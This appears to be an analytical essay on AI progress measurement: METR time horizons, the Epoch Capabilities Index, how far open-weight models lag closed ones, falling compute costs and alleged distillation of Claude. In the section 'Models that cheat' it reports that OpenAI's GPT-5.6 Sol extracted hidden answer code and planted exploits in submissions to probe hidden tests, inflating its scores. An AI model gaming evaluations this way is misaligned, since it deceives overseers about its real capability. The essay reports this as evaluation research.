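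Ramez Naam thinks companies' records of real work are a better guide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He says that data from Google also point to much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. These data matter because the tasks are real and messy. But four months is about one doubling at METR's recent pace, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR reports the largest speed-up.

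### Whether models had seen the test

Test scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public and the rest are private, so leaving out the public ones is a way to check for this. In most cases, doing so changed a model's 50% horizon by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards. If leaked tasks had produced the trend, the horizons should have fallen consistently.

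Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, and METR traced its 40% drop almost entirely to four public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at these tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. All four tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR explained that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon.

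Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones. METR's note on limitations says that avoiding inflated scores would require tasks more realistic than those the laboratories use for training. Results on the private tasks are good evidence against leaks, but weaker evidence that the gains carry over to ordinary work.

### What the doubling time depends on

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which years and tasks it includes. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals, which METR gives for only some of the estimates.

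| Models included | Original suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For pre-2023 models, METR kept the estimates from the original suite, so the two figures in the top row are partly based on the same data.

Whichever task suite METR uses, the doubling time is shorter when measured over more recent periods, as one would expect if progress sped up. But the switch to the new suite also made progress look faster, because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

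Later estimates of the doubling time fall between the extremes. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results, with data to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. For the November update, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long. This account is second-hand and its numbers are rounded, but it suggests that the faster trend continued as tasks got longer.

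### Why the top of METR's scale is unreliable

Until March 2026, METR's software contained a term that penalised steep curves. It made the fitted curves too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the best models. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Rearranging METR's formula gives

50% horizon = 2 hours × 4^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. With β at 1, the horizon is 8 hours. With β at 0.8, it is more than 11 hours, although the model did no better on the two-hour tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

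Even after the correction, METR's estimates for the best models remain uncertain. These models now succeed on most of METR's older tasks, so the length at which they would fail half the time lies near or beyond the longest task in the suite, which is under 30 hours. The estimated horizon therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length, and there are few long tasks to check that shape against. In METR's experiments, the version of the curve that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it had the same steepness for every model. It put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, compared with 12 in the published estimate. This is why METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable. METR had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report (METR, 2026).

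The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other lengths are estimates, about 80% of which fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, which probably inflates the best models' time horizons. METR tried to correct for this, which reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

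An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged, whereas an error that grows with task length can distort the doubling time. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if METR is consistently wrong about its longest tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November, or one doubling every 113 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 160 minutes, the doubling time was 193 days and there was no speed-up that year.

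This is a serious objection to relying on time horizons alone. But the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also shows a speed-up. For the speed-up to be a measurement error, METR's task lengths and the ECI would need unrelated errors that happened to produce the same pattern.

### Models that cheat

A model cheats on METR's tasks when it exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the task's rules, so that it scores well without doing the work. METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, detected more cheating than in any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

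| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five working years. At four months per doubling, the highest and lowest estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

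Cheating could distort the trend in either direction, because METR's usual rule is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly and too lenient if some cheating goes undetected. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR said that agents had also cheated in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. Other evidence is more useful here than another way of counting cheated runs. METR judged from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Sol's ECI score of 161.1, slightly below Fable 5's, supports that judgement.

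### Has the pace held?

The public ECI record rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 before September, so measuring to the end of August lowers the rate to 10 a year, but three-month gaps between records are not unusual. In these data, the rate of 14 points a year had lasted nearly two years, with no clear sign that it was falling or rising.

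If Ord's cost argument is right, the slope should eventually fall. The most useful data for checking this would be successive models' scores and the computing power that went into each model, but companies rarely publish the computing power.

A simple test is to compare progress at the recent pace with a return to the old one. The table extends the ECI record by 14 points a year at the recent pace and 6 at the old one. For time horizons, it starts from a 40-hour working week and assumes a doubling every 3.6 months at the recent pace or every 7 months at the old one.

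| | If the recent pace continues | If the older pace returns |
|---|---|---|
| ECI record, January 2027 | 170 | 166 |
| ECI record, January 2028 | 184 | 172 |
| 50% horizon, one year after reaching 40 hours | 400 hours | 130 hours |

January 2027 will be too soon to tell, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record at the recent pace runs from 166 to 176. By January 2028, the two cases would be 12 points apart. Settling the matter with time horizons will probably take several models, since each estimate can be off by a factor of two and the two cases differ only by a factor of three. METR would also need people to complete more of the long tasks, so that the result doesn't depend on guesses about how long those tasks take.

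Only tests that laboratories have not trained for could provide evidence that the speed-up is general. A steeper trend on WeirdML would be evidence, as would scores on tests of judgement that rise as quickly as coding scores when the tests are repeated with the same tasks and human markers.

METR's finding that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast can also be tested against the company's future public models. Estimates of the speed-up have risen as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz recalls a figure of 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Infobae, the figure in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. If those unreleased models are as good as METR's data suggest, Anthropic's public models should soon improve faster than they did before October 2025, on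 outside tests as well as its own. If the speed-up is a one-time gain from better tools, progress should then continue at a faster but steady rate. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, each new generation should exceed the trend of the earlier ones.

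## How far open-weight models are behind closed ones

Closed models set every ECI record in 2024 and 2025, but well-informed people still disagree widely about whether open-weight models kept up with them.

Some think open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40% less. Until then, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

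Others see a persistent gap. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. A preliminary ECI estimate placed it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* summed up the technical verdict after a week of use as "meh".

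Much of this disagreement is about how to define the lag. Its length depends on the choice of tests, how close two scores must be to count as a match, and whether one measures it on the day a new open-weight model comes out or the day before.

### From one year to three months

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind. According to TIME, Llama 3.1-405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Özcan and colleagues give the range in Epoch AI's report as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's later estimates, which use the ECI, are much shorter:

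| Published | Period covered | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | models available then | about 12 months | not given |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The brackets contain 90% intervals. The first two estimates cover much of the same period, so part of the drop from a year to three and a half months comes from the difference in method rather than from open models catching up. On the ECI, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a month old. The lag for Llama 3.1-405B can therefore be put at 16 months or one month, depending on the method.

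Both figures can be right because the frontier barely moved in between. It rose four points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about three points a year. At that pace, a two-point error in a model's score changes its estimated lag by more than seven months. At the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year, the same error changes the estimate by less than two months. Estimates of the lag before mid-2024 are therefore much less reliable than later ones.

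The rise from 3.5 months to 4 is too small to show that open-weight models fell further behind, since the earlier estimate's uncertainty interval easily includes four months. Epoch AI's October 2025 data also overstated the score gap, because they lacked scores for several new open-weight models. The best one Epoch had scored was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, about ten points below GPT-5. Epoch later gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released in July, a score of 145.8, which cuts the gap to about four points.

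### When a near-tie counts

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is the average lag across all days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates.

Epoch AI used bootstrap samples to define "significantly better". Each sample is a new set of benchmark scores drawn at random from the real set, with some scores repeated and others left out. Refitting the index on each sample gives every model a slightly different ECI score. Epoch AI treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, because an open-weight model can score lower in 94 out of 100 samples and still count as level.

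The updated DeepSeek-R1 of 28 May 2025 scored 142.2 (interval 139.2 to 148.2), and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.8 (139.8 to 148.7). These intervals overlap so much that R1 would almost certainly outscore o1 in more than 5% of samples. Under the 5% rule, R1 therefore matched the frontier as it stood until 25 March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1. If R1 needed a strictly higher score, it matched the frontier only as it stood before OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024.

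| | 5% rule | Strictly higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Last day R1 was level with the frontier | 24 March 2025 | 16 December 2024 |
| R1's lag on 28 May 2025 | 2.1 months | 5.4 months |

A difference of 0.6 points, far smaller than the error in either score, changes the lag by more than three months. This happens because the frontier rises in steps, so a model that falls just short of one frontier score is matched to the previous, lower one. The lag under the 5% rule would be even shorter if Gemini's three-point lead over R1 were also not significant.

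One can also measure the lag from the closed model's release until an open-weight model catches up, which is closer to what Epoch AI did in 2025. R1 caught up with o1 after 5.3 months if a near-tie counts. Otherwise, the lag was 7.2 months, ending when Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking. So "about five months behind" can come from counting near-ties with this method or excluding them with the other method.

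Requiring a strictly higher score raises Epoch AI's average lag for the first five months of 2026 from four months to six. Six months is probably the better single estimate from these data. It fits the 8-point score gap better, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8. The 5% rule also makes it easier for an open-weight model to count as level when Epoch AI has measured it less precisely.

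### How the lag grows between releases

After an open-weight model comes out, its lag grows by one day every day until a better one replaces it. The next table applies the strict rule to the main releases of 2024 and 2025:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jul 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1-405B | 0.9 | 1.1 months |
| 25 Dec 2024 | o1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 13.4 | 6.2 months |
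| 20 Jan 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | 1.2 months |
| 24 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 5.2 | 7.2 months |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.6 | 3.3 months |
| 31 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 months |

Averaged over every day from the release of Llama 3.1 to the end of 2025, open-weight models in this table lag closed ones by about four and a half months. The timing of releases can make the gap look much larger or smaller than that. In December 2024 an observer could have said that open-weight models were falling hopelessly behind, and four weeks later that they had nearly caught up.

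If every new open-weight model comes out with the same lag, then

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases.

If a new open-weight model comes out every four months, and each is two months behind the frontier at release, the lag grows to six months just before the next release and averages four. People who quote the lag at release will therefore tend to sound more optimistic about open-weight models than people who quote the average, even when they agree about everything else.

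The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives lags at release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a fixed index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, so that he could compare old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The last column here gives the closed model that came out on that date:

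| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | Matching closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed. It still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate Artificial Analysis index. Doubleword's *Prediction* had forecast in its title that a frontier open-source model would arrive on that day, but the leading open-weight model was still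 three months behind.

Kimi K3's lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot made the model available to customers through its own service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Counting from the earlier date shortens the lag from 95 days to 84.

### What a different choice of tests does

Fixed indexes disagree, especially about older models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index and puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind on release, level with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, the first closed model to pass V3's score was o1-preview, released in September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half months. That Artificial Analysis index consists of today's hard tests. Nearly all models from 2023 and 2024 do badly on them, so small differences between low scores decide which old models seem equal. The ECI is the better guide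 for that period because it includes easier tests that could separate the models of the time.

The research firm SemiAnalysis avoids comparing models across long periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened the era:

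| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | well over a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with every era. But they have only three eras, and the last result depends on which closed model they start from. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, the other leading model at the start of the agentic era, which is more than half of the previous era's 8.5 months. The first result is probably too long. Llama 3.1 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points on their scale, so an open-weight model they didn't test may well have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner. By Epoch AI's 2025 count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4, a stronger model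 than GPT-3.5 Turbo, about two months before Llama 3.1 came out.

Another limit of Cloutier and colleagues' method is that it measures only how long an open-weight model takes to match the first closed model of an era. By then, the closed frontier has advanced. They also acknowledge the limits of their scores. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their own benchmarks.

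When Doubleword repeated its analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, but that average combined opposite trends. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it grew moderately. Someone who mostly uses AI for coding could reasonably think the gap had almost gone.

### The American and British government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Department of Commerce. Its work comes with some political framing, which is less useful than the detailed results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

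At the end of 2025, CAISI (2025) compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, which was three months older:

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 90% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 92% | 93% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 87% | 84% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 63% | 56% |
| Cyber (CVE-Bench) | 66% | 51% |
| Cyber (Cybench) | 74% | 40% |

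Kimi was about level in mathematics and general knowledge but far behind in cyber tasks, where a model has to act as an agent over many steps. The tie on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence of parity, because the first DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 87.5% and almost every model now does well on it. Depending on which results they quote, people can use the same evaluation to argue for near-parity or a large gap.

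In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported that it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. It gave equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, two fields in which V4 did badly. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, V4 solved 46% of the private tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 63%. On CAISI's own private test of software engineering, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. But V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

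CAISI combines the results with a formula much like the ECI's and reports them on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. An eight-month lag therefore makes a large practical difference on tasks near the limit of V4's ability.

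GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second is a group of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The attack on the largest network AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

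The next table collects the estimates for two open-weight models at release. The figures in each column describe the same model:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | 2 months | |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | over 7 months | just under 7 months |
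| Five fields combined (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is shortest on public indexes and longest on long tasks and tests that include private questions. UK AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in a simulated attack lacks cyber skill or just loses track of a long plan.

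UK AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, though token prices differ. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would make up for part of the performance gap on tasks where V4 Pro sometimes succeeds, but not on steps it can never complete.

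The lag on cyber tasks has shortened. UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months for the two open-weight models from 2026. It warns that these figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps it has recorded.

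Kimi K3 was the first test of that, and its cyber capabilities were still far behind those of the best closed models in the month when headlines declared the American lead gone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In 41 attempts to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so 20 times on average.

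By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, so the lag in cyber has probably not kept shrinking since the spring.

### Why published lags may be too short or too long

The most important bias in estimates of the lag comes from tuning to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from WeirdML, compared the lag on public and private benchmarks. It set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. About 110 measurements gave a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

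The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder on tasks that resemble public tests, or don't fully remove test questions from their training data. If so, the lag in ordinary work could be even longer than on private benchmarks, which also favour easily checked problems. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, which few developers are likely to have trained for.

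But the private figure has its own biases. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup at the host can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its closed models' scores. The WeirdML team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements to keep, and overruled it only to restore some. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on its own rented processors and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found a lag of eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

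Unreleased models make every published lag too short, because companies sometimes finish a closed model long before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, the wait until Fable 5 was 114 days. Moonshot and Z.ai presumably hold models back for a while too, so the correction is only the difference between the two delays. It doesn't matter to a user choosing between products, but it could add several months for a government that wants to know what the best laboratories can already do.

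The estimated lag can also depend on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. Raschka and the WeirdML team measure backwards, from an open-weight model to the closed model it matches. People who plan ahead usually want to know how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed one. The lag for any matched pair is the same in both directions (4.3 months for R1 and o1-preview), but closed models that remain unmatched can't be included because their lags aren't known yet. If open-weight developers start to fall behind, backward-looking figures will therefore be slow to show it.

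### What one can defend for each period

For most of the first half of 2024, open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. From the release of Llama 3.1 to the end of 2025, the best-supported estimate is that they were three to five months behind on average on public tests of general ability, though the gap at any given time could be anywhere from one month to more than eight. They nearly caught up in July 2024 and January 2025, but only for weeks, and never on cyber tasks, where they were six to ten months behind in 2025.

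For late 2026, a gap of about half a year is easier to defend than near-parity or the 12 months at the top of the older estimates. The most favourable index puts the leading open-weight model three months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's strict average for early 2026 is six months, its cyber estimate is six to seven, and private tests suggest eight or more. Claims of parity are justified only for particular skills, such as front-end coding.

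Whether the lag is growing is less clear. The WeirdML team finds that it has grown since R1's release in January 2025, when the gap it measured was at its smallest. UK AISI finds that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but it compares with cyber results from 2025, when open-weight models were already doing badly and so had more room to catch up.

The gap in ability is a little clearer. Mowshowitz says of the lag that "the months are denser now", and ECI scores support this. Six months of progress added about three points at the pace of the older, non-reasoning models and adds seven at the recent pace. To stay half a year behind, an open-weight developer now has to improve its models more than twice as fast as before.

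## Why open-weight models caught up, and whether they can keep up

Developers of open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier while using far less computing power than the leading American companies. They could copy published methods, and the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling. They could also train on the outputs of better models, and they had commercial reasons to publish their weights. These effects overlap, so estimates of each can't simply be added up. For example, a model trained on a better model's outputs also needs less compute.

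### Published methods and people

When a laboratory publishes a working method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments behind it. DeepSeek published its GRPO algorithm in February 2024 and its full recipe for R1 in January 2025, and any developer could use them. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but releasing the model still helped rivals by proving that training for long reasoning worked. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists this proof of concept among the reasons followers can improve quickly. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, though DeepSeek had published GRPO well before either model.

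Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. But the flow of people probably favours the American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It suggests that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to know by how many months a researcher's departure changes the lag, so the effect of this mechanism is the hardest to estimate.

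### How quickly last year's frontier gets cheaper

The best-known estimate of falling compute comes from Ho and colleagues, who relate a model's ability C to the number of operations F used in training:

C = k ln F + b.

Here F is training compute, k is the gain in ability for each unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so ln F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year without any loss of ability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the training compute needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth each year.

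The range around this estimate runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better training data may account for most of the improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates, of about a three- or fourfold fall a year.

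*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gets a much higher figure by measuring something closer to what open-weight developers do. For each of several scores on an Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year by the median estimate and 57-fold by a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which is a good reason to distrust the method's precision.

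One reader objected that the result came from two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He withdrew the objection after a new analysis without them gave estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. He also objected that newer models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to answering, and those objections still stand. The essay's overall estimate for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Distillation may explain some of the difference from Ho and colleagues' result, because they left distilled models out of their data.

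A company with much less compute than the leader can match last year's frontier but not this year's. Suppose the leader trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, at the sixfold rate, reaching the same ability takes only 17 units, so a follower with 20 units can match that model. But Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better algorithms and data explain only 0.297 of that. The rest implies that the leader's compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. The leader therefore has 450 units by then, and the follower is still about 11 months behind.

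If both use equally good methods, then

lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(4.5 × c),

where c is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. The table gives the lag for three values of c:

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | c = 3 | c = 6 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1/5 | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
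| 1/10 | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1/25 | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

A tenfold disadvantage in compute therefore means a lag of less than a year on most of these assumptions. DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that an experimental version took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of its guess for GPT-5. The formula then gives a lag of ten months at c = 6 and seven and a half at c = 20. V3.2 came out seven and a half months after o3, the first closed model with a higher ECI score. This supports the faster rate only slightly, because GPT-5's compute is a guess and newer models had passed GPT-5 by then.

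The formula may overestimate what small developers can achieve. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that help more at larger scale, so a follower with less compute would gain less from them.

### What distillation adds

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models, which the owners' terms prohibit.

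In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

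According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning on tasks that a simple program can't grade. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of its account.

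The accusations grew in September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. Two days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had named six Chinese companies. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's own. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

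Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Other leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation drove their progress. These denials don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's evidence, because a company can train on Claude's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

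The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be about a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used in one stage of training R1, so they could matter in the same stage of training a later model. But if each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 0.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training data. At the same length, even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal only about 2% of that.

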